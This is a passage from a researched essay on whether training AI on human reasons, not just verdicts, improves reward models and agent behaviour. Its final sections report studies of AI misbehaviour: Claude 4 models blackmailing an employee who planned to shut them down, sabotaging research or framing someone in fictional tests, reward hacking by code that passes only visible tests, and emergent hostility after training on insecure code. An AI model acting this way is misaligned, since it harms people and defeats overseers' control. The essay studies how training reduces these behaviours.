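Blumenau asked many of them the same questions again a few months later. If giving reasons made people's answers less random, those who gave reasons should have been more consistent from one survey to the next. The correlation between their two sets of answers was only 0.007 higher than in the other group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.049. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that explanations will remove random noise from human labels.

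Both results may be right. Liu's judges faced an unfamiliar case and had a professional rule against letting sympathy or disgust decide it, so writing out their reasons could remind them of a standard they already accepted. Voters have no such agreed rule for setting the top rate of tax, and many had probably settled their views long before the survey.

### The effect of an audience

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to someone else. A 1999 research review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that only a narrow kind of accountability makes people think more self-critically. People must learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it, and they must not know what their audience thinks. They must also believe that the audience is well informed, wants an accurate judgment, has a legitimate reason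 to ask, and cares more about how they reached the judgment than about what they decided. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

These conditions rule out easier ways of coping. People who know their reader's opinion can adopt it, and people who have already given an answer can concentrate on defending it. Someone who can do neither has to anticipate objections from several points of view, and may find that one of them is right.

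Even asking people to explain their process may have no effect. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, taught people to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from four visible features, such as leg length. In 20 of 250 training rounds, chosen at random, some participants had to explain their estimate so that another person could reproduce it. This is close to what a person does when explaining a ruling for an AI.

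Those participants' estimates for new bugs were off by an average of 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 50, compared with 5.5 for people who explained nothing. In a second experiment with a simpler rule, the average errors were 6.2 and 5.8. Neither difference was good evidence that explaining affected accuracy. Explaining made people less confident, but only in the rounds when they had to explain. Hoffmann and colleagues note that earlier research had also found that people who must explain their process use more information, including more that is irrelevant.

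Having to give reasons had a large effect on how American officials awarded certain government contracts. From March 2011, officials had to publicly justify awarding certain small-business contracts worth more than $20 million without competition. Smaller contracts in the same programme remained exempt. Stiglitz (2021), in *Empty Reasons?*, estimated that the requirement reduced the chance of an award without competition by 35 to 50 percentage points. The larger figure came from comparing contracts on either side of the threshold. In the published version, Stiglitz (2025) reports that sophisticated entities had sorted themselves around the threshold, which undermines that comparison. The other method still shows a substantial effect.

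The officials had to explain only one of their two options, so some may have chosen competition to avoid the paperwork. They also awarded fewer large contracts, and firms around Washington became more likely to win them. A content moderator who must explain every removal but can leave a post up without comment has the same incentive to avoid removals.

### When explaining makes a choice worse

The best-known evidence for Mansfield's side is *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), in which 49 students tasted five brands of strawberry jam that experts had already rated. Some students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, and their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the experts', compared with 0.55 for the other students. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion,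 and so did those who evaluated every attribute of every course.

Wilson's explanation is that people think of reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible, then adjust their preference to fit them. A taster may find lumps easier to describe than flavour, and so give the lumps too much weight.

Agreement with experts is an awkward standard here, since a student may sincerely like a jam that experts dislike. A better standard is the student's later satisfaction, which Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) measured in a later experiment. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice when the researchers contacted them a few weeks later. On that evidence, analysing their reasons had made the recorded choice a worse guide to what the students wanted.

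Few studies have tried to replicate this famous result. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little?*, returned to the choice of courses with a modified procedure, mainly to study the mechanism. The jam result still rests largely on the original 49 students. A bolder claim, that people make better complex choices when something distracts them from thinking, did badly in a 2015 replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues with 399 participants. That study tested distraction, not the analysis of reasons, but it gives reason to doubt that thinking generally harms decisions.

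Liu points out that the harmful effects of giving reasons appear mainly in matters of taste, whereas judging usually calls for analysis. Human feedback for AI includes both. Checking whether an answer reveals somebody's address is like the judges' task, while choosing the better of two poems is closer to jam tasting. Having to explain the choice of poem may push a rater towards whatever is easiest to describe, such as length or regular rhyme.

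### Reasons for a decision already made

Writing reasons can also leave a bias in place and make the biased ruling look respectable. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) again found that facts outside the law could influence serving Chinese judges, and showed that judges can use a range of legal techniques to justify the biased result. A judge who knows many ways to distinguish a precedent or interpret a standard will seldom be unable to write an opinion that supports the result they prefer. Having to give reasons may therefore constrain expert judges less.

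Having to give reasons may not restrain judges if somebody else writes them. In the published version of his study, Liu added an experiment in which judges delegated writing the reasons, much as some judges have clerks draft their opinions, and found that delegation reinforced the bias.

*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen that now works in a similar way with a language model. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons. Liu and Li expect this pattern to last. The judge may still notice a problem while revising, but by then she has a decision to defend and a fluent draft supporting it. An AI that later learned from such opinions would be learning partly from another model's arguments for a decision the judge had already made.

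### Verdict first or reasons first

A developer who collects rulings has to choose whether judges give their verdict or write their reasons first, and Liu's motorcycle case shows how much can depend on that order. Two groups of judges from the same courts gave verdicts and reasons for the same case. An AI would learn from the judges who gave the verdict first that a sympathetic defendant usually pays less than the full amount, but from those who wrote first that he usually pays all of it.

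Developers should ask for the verdict before the reasons if the AI has to predict what rulers do in everyday work, when nobody asks them to explain. If the AI has to decide as rulers would on reflection, the reasons should usually come first, at least where the rulers accept some standard that their first reaction may violate. For matters of taste, the poster experiment suggests taking the verdict first in either case. Mixing the two orders in one dataset without marking which was used is risky. If a developer asks for reasons before the verdict only in difficult cases, the AI may attribute a change in the verdicts to the difficulty of the cases when it was caused by writing the reasons.

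Recording a quick verdict, asking for reasons and then allowing a revision keeps both answers. But people will probably change their minds less this way than if they had written their reasons first, because the first verdict gives them something to defend. Randomly assigning people to the two orders would show how much the order matters for a particular kind of case.

The order also affects recorded confidence. Judges in the bribe case were 72 per cent confident on average when they decided directly and 64 per cent when they wrote first. In the theft case, where nothing improper was influencing them, confidence was slightly higher when they wrote first. Many preference datasets record how strongly a rater prefers one output, and those ratings might shift in the same way even when the preferred output stays the same.

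Raters usually know that a supervisor with the company's guidelines will read their explanations. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that many will then give whichever verdict the guidelines make easiest to defend. This does no harm if the raters are only meant to apply the company's policy. If the developer wants the raters' own judgment, asking for explanations may make the labels less faithful to it. It would help to keep the company's preferred answer from the raters and to tell them that the reader wants to understand how they decided. If the partner thinks a regulator may one day read the file, he may similarly choose the ruling that looks best on paper.

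In the bribe case, a minute's wait reduced the gap in sentences as much as writing did, so a developer who only wants more careful verdicts might get them more easily with a delay. However, the extra minute that Blumenau's respondents spent made no difference, and a delay gives the AI no reasons to learn from. Benjamin Franklin recommended a much slower method in a letter that The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* quotes. Over three or four days, he listed arguments for and against as they occurred to him. This might reduce the influence of whichever reason comes to mind first, but most developers would find it too slow for thousands of labels.

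### Do required explanations improve preference labels?

Some builders of preference datasets already collect explanations. *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes how Zhilin Wang and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA did so in 2024 for an extension of HelpSteer2, a public set of human judgments on AI responses. Their raters marked which of two responses they preferred and how strongly, and wrote a justification. Wang and colleagues present the justifications as a way to make the data easier to interpret. That is a sensible aim, but the dataset can't show whether writing justifications changed the raters' preferences, because every preference in it has one.

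The clearest measurement comes from a simpler task, rating how relevant web pages are to search queries. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to do this and required some of them to also supply the text from the page that supported their rating. Across about 10,000 judgments, these workers gave more reliable ratings than the others, and with some practice took hardly any longer.

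Part of that gain may have come from making careless workers read the page, in which case a developer whose raters are already careful would gain less. The workers also gave reasons that others could check against the page, and they judged relevance, for which experts can often supply a correct answer. When a rater chooses between two helpful replies, the only correct answer may be the one the rater would choose on reflection. To find out whether explaining brings labels closer to that choice, a developer would have to require explanations from only a random half of the raters, then later ask all of them to judge the same pairs again with plenty of time.

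## Do models predict human judgments better when they learn from reasons as well as verdicts?

A developer can train one model on raters' verdicts alone and another on the verdicts with the raters' explanations, then test which better predicts verdicts that neither has seen. In most such comparisons, the model trained with explanations has done better. Its advantage is usually a few percentage points on cases like those in training, but it can be much larger on cases that break a pattern that held throughout the training data.

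### Two cubes with swapped colours

The clearest example comes from *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulated robot arm that must pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every training comparison, the person giving the labels prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward model can reproduce all the labels by scoring red boxes highly, but it may then favour the wrong box when the large one is blue.

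The researchers built this trap into a simulator, with cubes in place of boxes. In the "pick" task, the larger cube was red in every training comparison, and in the "place" task it was blue. For each task they made 1,000 comparisons between a recording of the arm handling the larger cube and one of it handling the smaller cube. The label always favoured the larger cube, and the stated reason was that it was larger. They swapped the colours for the test.

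Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each input as a vector, a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts the neural network that turns a recording τ into a vector φ(τ), but not the language model that turns the task description into a vector θ and the stated reason into a vector ψ. The recording's score is the inner product φ(τ)·θ, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

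ReCouPLe splits φ(τ) into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi(\tau)\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^{2}}\,\psi \qquad\qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi(\tau) - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The score splits in the same way. The part r∥ = φ∥·θ comes from the feature that the reason names, and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ comes from everything else. If the label prefers recording A to recording B, training tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

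$$-\log\frac{e^{r_{\parallel}(A)}}{e^{r_{\parallel}(A)}+e^{r_{\parallel}(B)}} \;+\; \lambda_1\bigl(r_{\perp}(A)-r_{\perp}(B)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{|r_{\parallel}|}{|r_{\parallel}|+|r_{\perp}|}-\alpha\right)$$

The logarithmic term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, except that it uses only r∥, so the named feature has to account for the label. The squared term is an equality penalty, which grows when anything other than the named feature separates A from B. The last term stops r∥ from taking up more than a fraction α of the score. Without it, the network could move the whole score, including colour's contribution, into the reason's direction. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties.

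Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large cube gets 3 points for its size and a small one gets 1, while red adds 2 points and blue adds none. In training, the large red cube beats the small blue one by 5 to 1. After the colours are swapped, the large blue cube and the small red one tie at 3. The equality penalty reduces the 2 points that red adds during training. Once they are gone, the large cube wins by 3 to 1 whatever its colour.

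The table gives the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scored the right recording higher, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Pick, original colours | Pick, colours swapped | Place, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from one task | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Labels from both tasks | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Labels and reasons, naive method | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
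| Labels and reasons, ReCouPLe | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

All four models look equally good with the original colours, but they differ when the colours are swapped, even though every model had the words "larger cube" in its task description. The swap also shows that adding reasons to the data does little by itself. The naive method trains the model to rate the preferred recording higher on the stated reason, but the rest of the score can still follow colour.

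Most of ReCouPLe's gain depends on the equality penalty. Without it, average accuracy on the swapped tests falls from 0.87 to 0.73. In effect, the penalty treats every reason as if the person judging had added "and nothing else counted", which also narrowed the law firm partner's ruling to a single rule. That was true here, because the two recordings in each pair differed in little that mattered apart from size. A looser version of the method, which only requires the named feature to count for more than everything else, scored 0.63 on the swapped pick test.

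Reasons also helped more than extra labels. With 200 comparisons per task, ReCouPLe scored 0.73 on that test, while a model with 2,000 comparisons and no reasons scored 0.69. When only a quarter of the 1,000 comparisons came with a reason, ReCouPLe still scored 0.78. The gap was wider when the models worked from camera images. ReCouPLe scored 0.71, while a model trained on labels alone scored 0.17, far below chance, so it was evidently choosing by colour.

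ReCouPLe did not always outperform training on labels alone. When the researchers trained on four cube tasks together, it scored 0.86 on a swapped "pull" task, against 0.91 for labels alone. In a separate set of tasks, the arm had to move a puck to a goal, and the reasons varied between comparisons. ReCouPLe predicted preferences better than labels alone on a new task in this set (0.66 against 0.55), but worse on one of its training tasks (0.84 against 0.89).

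In all these experiments, a program with access to the true reward supplied the reasons. For the cubes, it attached the same correct reason to every label. For the puck, it calculated how much each component of the true reward favoured the preferred recording, then drew one component at random, with higher odds for those that favoured it more. The resulting reasons were sometimes minor and could occasionally be wrong, but Hwang and colleagues did not measure the effect of false reasons. ReCouPLe has no protection against them. If every reason had been "the cube is red", ReCouPLe would have fitted all the pick labels just as well, and the equality penalty would have worked to remove size from the scores.

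### Marking the reasons along with the verdict

People's explanations are messier than a program's. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasons before naming the better response. The models learned from explanations that human experts had written for HelpSteer3, a public collection of comparisons between AI responses. Most of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen language models.

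A language model first breaks each expert's explanation into separate points and drops vague remarks. Rationale consistency is the share of these points that the reasons given by the model being tested recover. A second language model compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each of the tested model's reasons can count towards only one of the expert's points, so a single broad remark cannot match them all. The consistency for each comparison is the total score of the best possible matching divided by the number of expert points, and the reported figure is the average over all comparisons.

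In one comparison, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The expert preferred response B, noting that response A never named the product, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, but also that B left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose B. o3's reasons matched three of the expert's four points, while o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini credited B for a heading that promised advertisements "Under 100 Characters" and did not check whether A's were longer. Relying on the heading is a shortcut, because a response could include it and still exceed the limit.

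The researchers tested 19 models in this way, and even the best reached a consistency of only about 0.4. They then trained two Qwen models with a reward that multiplies a mark for the reasons by a mark for the verdict:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The verdict mark is 1 if the model agrees with the human label and 0 otherwise. The mark for the reasons is higher when the model recovers more of the expert's points and lists them early. Suppose the expert made four points and the model gives three reasons, of which the first and third match. Each match adds the fraction of reasons up to and including it that match, so the first adds 1 and the third adds ⅔. The total is divided by the expert's four points, which gives a mark of (1 + ⅔)/4, or about 0.42. If the first two reasons had matched instead, the mark would be 0.5. If the verdict is wrong, the mark for the reasons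 is zero.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with the verdict mark alone. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on two sets of test comparisons. RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect subtle differences without being misled by style, and JudgeBench focuses on hard knowledge and reasoning questions.

| Model and training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
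| 14 billion parameters, labels alone | 83.6 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| 14 billion parameters, labels and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 | 82.9 |
| 30 billion parameters, labels alone | 84.9 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| 30 billion parameters, labels and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 | 84.6 |

Training on labels alone also made the models' reasons worse. Consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 with labels alone, but rose from 0.25 to 0.37 with reasons. With labels alone, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other grew from 18 to 62 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to skip demanding checks because easier cues earned the same reward.

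The improvement in reasons hardly carried over to creative writing. On 207 comparisons of creative texts, with explanations from a different group of people, consistency was 0.24 before training, 0.17 after training on labels alone and 0.25 after training with reasons. Training on the experts' reasons thus prevented a decline but taught the model little about what these other readers noticed.

Verdicts were still essential to training. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because the training no longer rewarded correct verdicts.

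### Better judgment or better prediction?

During training, the two versions of the Qwen model agreed with the human labels about equally often. The advantage of reasons appeared only on the benchmarks, which use other material. This fits the hypothesis that reasons help most when the new cases are unlike the old ones, but the version trained with reasons may instead have learned to look for specific errors. Much of both benchmarks covers mathematics, code and facts, where the better response is usually the correct one, so finding more errors would raise the model's score even if it were no better at predicting what a particular person would prefer. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, for example, reasons raised the smaller model's score from 56 to 67 per cent.

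Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, ran a closer test, using human choices that they kept out of training and explanations from the same HelpSteer3 collection. This second Alibaba team noted that a model choosing between two responses is right half the time by guessing, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasons. By their measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26 per cent of its correct verdicts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so with 34 per cent. Correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare in mathematics, where a guess is seldom right.

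Training a model to match reference reasons narrows this gap but does not close it. In one test in *R-Align* (2026), a model trained this way chose the right response in 73 per cent of comparisons, but it both chose correctly and gave matching reasons in only 48 per cent.

The second Alibaba team's reward was more lenient than the first team's, which multiplied scores together. A wrong verdict earned 0 and a right one earned 1, plus a bonus if the model's main arguments overlapped enough with the human critique. On the HelpSteer3 comparisons held back for testing, accuracy was 73.8 per cent with the bonus and 71.3 per cent without it. The averages over seven benchmarks were 63.4 and 61.6 per cent. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8, which does not match its seven scores.) Creative writing again gained little, with accuracy on LitBench rising from 65.4 to 65.8 per cent.

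Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, gave the reasons more structure. Their model first lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material ones into criteria and judges both responses by each criterion before giving its verdict. The list of immaterial differences covers what did not count, which people tend to leave out of their explanations.

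They started from a model that had already learned to write in this format and continued its training in two ways.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Human choices from HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.2 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| Further training on labels alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 75.1 |
| Further training on labels and reasons | 86.1 | 76.1 | 77.7 |

Training on labels alone raised the model's score on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, which penalizes models swayed by style. A model that had learned a shortcut would likely show this pattern. Training with reasons improved both scores.

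In both studies, learning from reasons rather than labels alone improved predictions of human choices in HelpSteer3 by about 2.6 percentage points. Wang, Wang and colleagues used reasons written by human raters, while Chen and colleagues used reasons written by a large language model and kept them only if the model's verdict agreed with the original label. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but the similar gains suggest that part of the benefit comes from making a model compare responses carefully, which doesn't require knowing why the raters decided as they did.

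HelpSteer3 also combines the judgments of many people. None of these experiments tests whether reasons help a model extend the judgment of one person, such as the law firm partner, whose views may differ from the typical rater's. Knowing his reasons should matter most in that case, because the model cannot rely on what people usually think.

### When some rulings have reasons and others do not

A developer will seldom have an explanation for every label. ReCouPLe still performed well when three quarters of the reasons were missing. But when Wang, Wang and colleagues gave the bonus for good critiques only on the data that had human critiques, and rewarded the verdict alone on the rest, their model did worse than one trained on labels alone.

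They blame conflicting rewards. On one part of the data, a correct verdict earned more with a good critique than with a poor one, while on the other part it earned the same with either. ReCouPLe applies the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss to comparisons without reasons, and the network's representation of size carries over from the comparisons that have them.

The Alibaba team fixed the problem by training another model to estimate how well a critique would match a human one. This model supplies the bonus wherever the human critique is missing. The method worked only if the team kept retraining the estimator during the main training, because the critiques it assessed kept changing. On test cases similar to the training data, the final model did about as well as one trained with human critiques for all the data.

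The human critiques did clearly help as a standard for checking a model's reasoning. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or flawed. When GPT-5 mini assessed these critiques on its own, it agreed with 49 per cent of the labels. When it instead measured how far their main arguments overlapped with what a human had written, agreement rose to 86 per cent, a large difference, though from a small sample.

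### Studies in which reasons added nothing

Researchers were teaching machines with reasons before today's language models existed. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked people to highlight the passages that supported each label, so that a classifier could learn from fewer examples. Later results were less encouraging. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, stored explanations of past cases and gave a model those that seemed relevant to each new case. This did not improve its predictions on three existing datasets. They concluded from experiments with artificial data that explanations help only if they reveal something the model cannot infer as well from the case alone, also bear on other cases, and are linked to those cases by an easily computed feature.

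The reason in the cube experiment meets these conditions, because size decides every case and the labels alone can't show whether the rule is size or colour. Many human explanations don't meet them. A rater's comment that one response "is clearer" gives a capable language model little new information, and a remark about one wrong date doesn't help it predict any other comparison.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a direct negative result from the NVIDIA dataset whose raters had to justify each preference. The researchers trained some models to write a justification like the human ones before choosing between two responses, and another to give only the choice. The model that learned from the choice alone did better. The researchers suggest that a model can work out why a response is better, and that its own implicit account may be more useful than the human explanation. They add that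 their dataset had only 6,600 tasks and that raters wrote in free form, so more structured reasons might give a different result.

Models that learned from more than one justification per task scored 88.1 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 86.1 per cent for those that learned from only one. This may be because raters who agree on a verdict can have different reasons for it.

The successes of 2026 relied on similar explanations, from the successor to this dataset. The training methods may explain some of the difference. The NVIDIA models learned to imitate whole explanations, including their phrasing and padding. Wang, Liu and colleagues reduced each explanation to its specific points and let the model make them in its own way. Their models were also newer and had learned to reason at length before answering. No published comparison separates these possible causes.

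### How far past decisions go without reasons

In four of the five groups that Chen and Zhang tested, a language model was much more accurate when it worked from bare past verdicts than from written guidelines. In the fifth group, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, the gain of 10.6 percentage points was not statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suspect that the method of decision matters less there because the forum's moderators are so tolerant of doubtful comments.

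The overall result counts against relying on guidelines, but not against reasoned opinions. A guideline such as "be civil" is a general rule written in advance, so it does not explain why the moderators removed one rude comment and kept another. Moderators may also depart from their own guidelines. Past decisions capture those departures, and so would a record of decisions that included the moderator's reason for each one.

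To choose relevant precedents, the language model had to identify which similarities mattered, and it could draw on general knowledge of why moderators remove things, which the record lacked. Most readers, for example, can guess why a moderator would remove an advertisement for a chat group. Bare verdicts are therefore likely to suffice when the obvious reason is the right one and close precedents are available. For two of the groups, accuracy stopped rising after three to five similar cases.

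Neither condition holds for the daughter's second message to the law firm, because the reason for the partner's refusal wasn't obvious and no earlier case in the file resembled a request from an administrator.

### Training on wrong reasons

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, are among the few who have deliberately tested bad reasons. They trained chatbots directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. To the usual training objective they added a term that rewards the chatbot for assigning a high probability to the reason, given the two responses and the verdict. One language model wrote the reasons, and another, GPT-4o, judged the trained chatbots' answers. The study therefore measured answer quality, which is at best an indirect sign of how well a model predicts human verdicts.

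Models learned about as much from 3,000 comparisons with good reasons as from 9,000 with labels alone. They learned faster from general reasons, such as one answer being more concise, than from detailed reasons that referred to the particular question. This agrees with Hase and Bansal's condition that an explanation must bear on other cases.

The researchers then shuffled the detailed reasons, so that each comparison came with a reason from a different comparison, and turned the general reasons into their opposites. The chatbot trained on shuffled reasons lost 99 per cent of its contests with the chatbot trained on the original reasons, and the one trained on reversed reasons lost 87 per cent.

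Just and colleagues did not test these damaged versions against a chatbot with labels alone, so the experiment does not directly show that bad reasons are worse than none. Bad reasons probably were worse in this case, because the chatbot with good reasons beat the damaged versions 87 and 99 per cent of the time, but beat the chatbot with labels alone only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

These errors are also easy to catch. A shuffled reason is about the wrong question, and a reversed one contradicts its label, so a developer could filter out most of both kinds before training. The partner's false reason, "no authority", would pass any such filter because it was about the right request and supported the verdict, and the daughter did lack authority when he wrote it.

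## Does teaching a language model why change what it does in new situations?

Reward models only judge other models' answers, but an agent like the one at the law firm has to act, often in situations that nobody foresaw during its training. Developers train such agents partly on transcripts of good behaviour, which can show the right action with or without the reasons for it. If training on reasons can get a reward model to ignore the colour of a cube, it might also help an agent behave well in unforeseen situations.

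### Dilemmas with an unethical way out

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model that handled a company's e-mail learned that an employee was having an affair and was about to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22 per cent of the time across three tests, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

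The researchers first had Claude write dilemmas much like those in the tests and answer them. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude behaved well and trained the model on these, but it still misbehaved 15 per cent of the time.

They then collected new answers to such dilemmas, this time giving Claude extra instructions as it wrote. The most effective set told it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to object openly to rules it found unjust and to leave the final decision to humans. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the dilemmas and answers. They again kept only transcripts in which Claude behaved correctly. These answers discussed ethics and values more often, and training on them cut misconduct to about 3 per cent.

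The last dataset moved the dilemma from the AI to a user who asks it for advice. In one transcript, a security engineer for a power grid wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold. It asks what caused the accident that led to the approval rule, and suggests speeding up the approvals or automating only the steps that are easy to reverse.

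Claude wrote both sides of these conversations. It drafted and improved a user's question, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. The table gives each dataset's size in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct in the test dilemmas |
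|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, right conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, right conduct and more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, questions not improved | about 3 million | 2% |
| Advice to users, answers not rewritten | about 3 million | 19% |

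The advice set did as well as a dataset 28 times its size, although it contained no agents and no temptations for the AI itself. It also produced the best overall score on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

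### Did the reasons make the difference?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results fit that conclusion, but they did not compare reasoned opinions with bare verdicts. Even the plain transcripts contained reasons. In one, an AI at a boat-repair yard reads staff e-mails that suggest sabotaging a rival system. It refuses, explaining that sabotage would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. The more effective transcripts contained more reasoning about the ethics.

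They also showed somewhat different conduct. In a sample from the more effective set, the assistant refuses to falsify performance data and also plans to document the problem, say openly that the test is unfair and take the matter through proper channels. A model could learn from such transcripts that there is an acceptable way to object, which might keep it from blackmail even if it learned nothing about why blackmail is wrong.

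Rewriting the advice raises a similar difficulty. The original answers also gave advice about ethical problems, and Claude had written them under an instruction to follow the constitution. They almost certainly gave reasons, yet they barely reduced misconduct. The rewrite lowered the figure from 19 per cent to 1. This may be because the new answers had better reasons, better recommendations or a more consistent character, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

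Some of the other improvements involved no reasons. In one experiment, the researchers took ordinary training conversations in which a user makes a harmful request, added descriptions of software tools irrelevant to the request, and made the background instructions more varied. Training on the altered conversations improved behaviour in the test dilemmas slightly faster. Variety alone therefore helps a little, and it may also have helped the advice set.

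A stricter test would keep every recommendation in the advice set and change only the reasons given for it. One version could give no reasons, and another could replace the ethical reasons with self-interested ones, such as the risk of getting caught. If the model trained on self-interested reasons behaved as well when nobody was watching as the one trained on ethical reasons, the content of the reasons would matter less than Anthropic thinks.

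The experiment also differs from the law firm's problem in where the reasons come from. Claude worked out what the constitution implied for each dilemma and revised its draft until it fit. No human ruled on the individual dilemmas, so there were no human judge's actual reasons for the stated ones to differ from. The partner's stated reasons may be inaccurate, so good results with Claude's consistent reasons don't show that an agent would learn as well from the partner's.

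The tests used only three kinds of fictional dilemma, which cover few of the ways an agent can go wrong, and Kutasov and colleagues accept that their evaluations may miss others. The blackmail scenario could not have been in the models' original training text, which was collected before Anthropic published it. The reasons in these datasets were explanations addressed to users, and they may not reflect the process behind a model's decision.

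### The same answers with a different explanation

The effect of an explanation is easier to isolate if the answers stay the same and only the accompanying text changes. Two research groups did this in October 2025 with a method both call inoculation prompting. They wanted to train a model on flawed examples without teaching it the flaw, so they gave each training example an instruction that asks for the flaw, then left the instruction out when the model was in use.

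Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried it on restaurant reviews in *Inoculation Prompting*. The model had to predict how positive each review was on a scale from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned the ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored lower, so "ambiance means a good review" was a perfect shortcut. The researchers reversed this pattern for the test, much as Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours of the cubes.

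Ordinary training made the model rely on the shortcut, and its accuracy on the test fell. Other models were trained on the same reviews and scores, but with an instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance. The best wording of this instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well, so the benefit did not come merely from an extra sentence in the prompt.

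The method also worked when the model was trained on programs written to cheat. Each program passed the one test the model could see but did not solve the problem in general, which is a form of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task). When the training prompts asked for such solutions, the model learned much less cheating. With two of the four wordings of this request, it solved more problems correctly than it had before training, probably because the examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code.

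Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used a simpler example in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. It then answered unrelated questions in the same way. When the training examples began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

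They also studied a more serious problem, emergent misalignment. Models that learn to write insecure code, for example, may start to express hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. An instruction that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced this wider effect, although the model still learned to write insecure code. An instruction saying that its code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a placebo with nearly the same wording, which said only that users often ask for code, did not.

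Earlier researchers had found that training on insecure code does less damage when the prompts ask for the code as teaching material. Tan and colleagues think this works the same way. Of these cases, it also comes closest to giving an ordinary reason, because a legitimate purpose explains why a decent assistant would write insecure code.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related result for reinforcement learning in November 2025. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave elsewhere. When the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

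The law firm could use the same effect. Suppose an intruder gets into the firm's e-mail and the partner refuses every request for a week. An agent that learns from those refusals alone may become more secretive in general. If each refusal carries the note "refuse everything until the system is secure", the agent can attribute the refusals to the emergency and keep its other habits.

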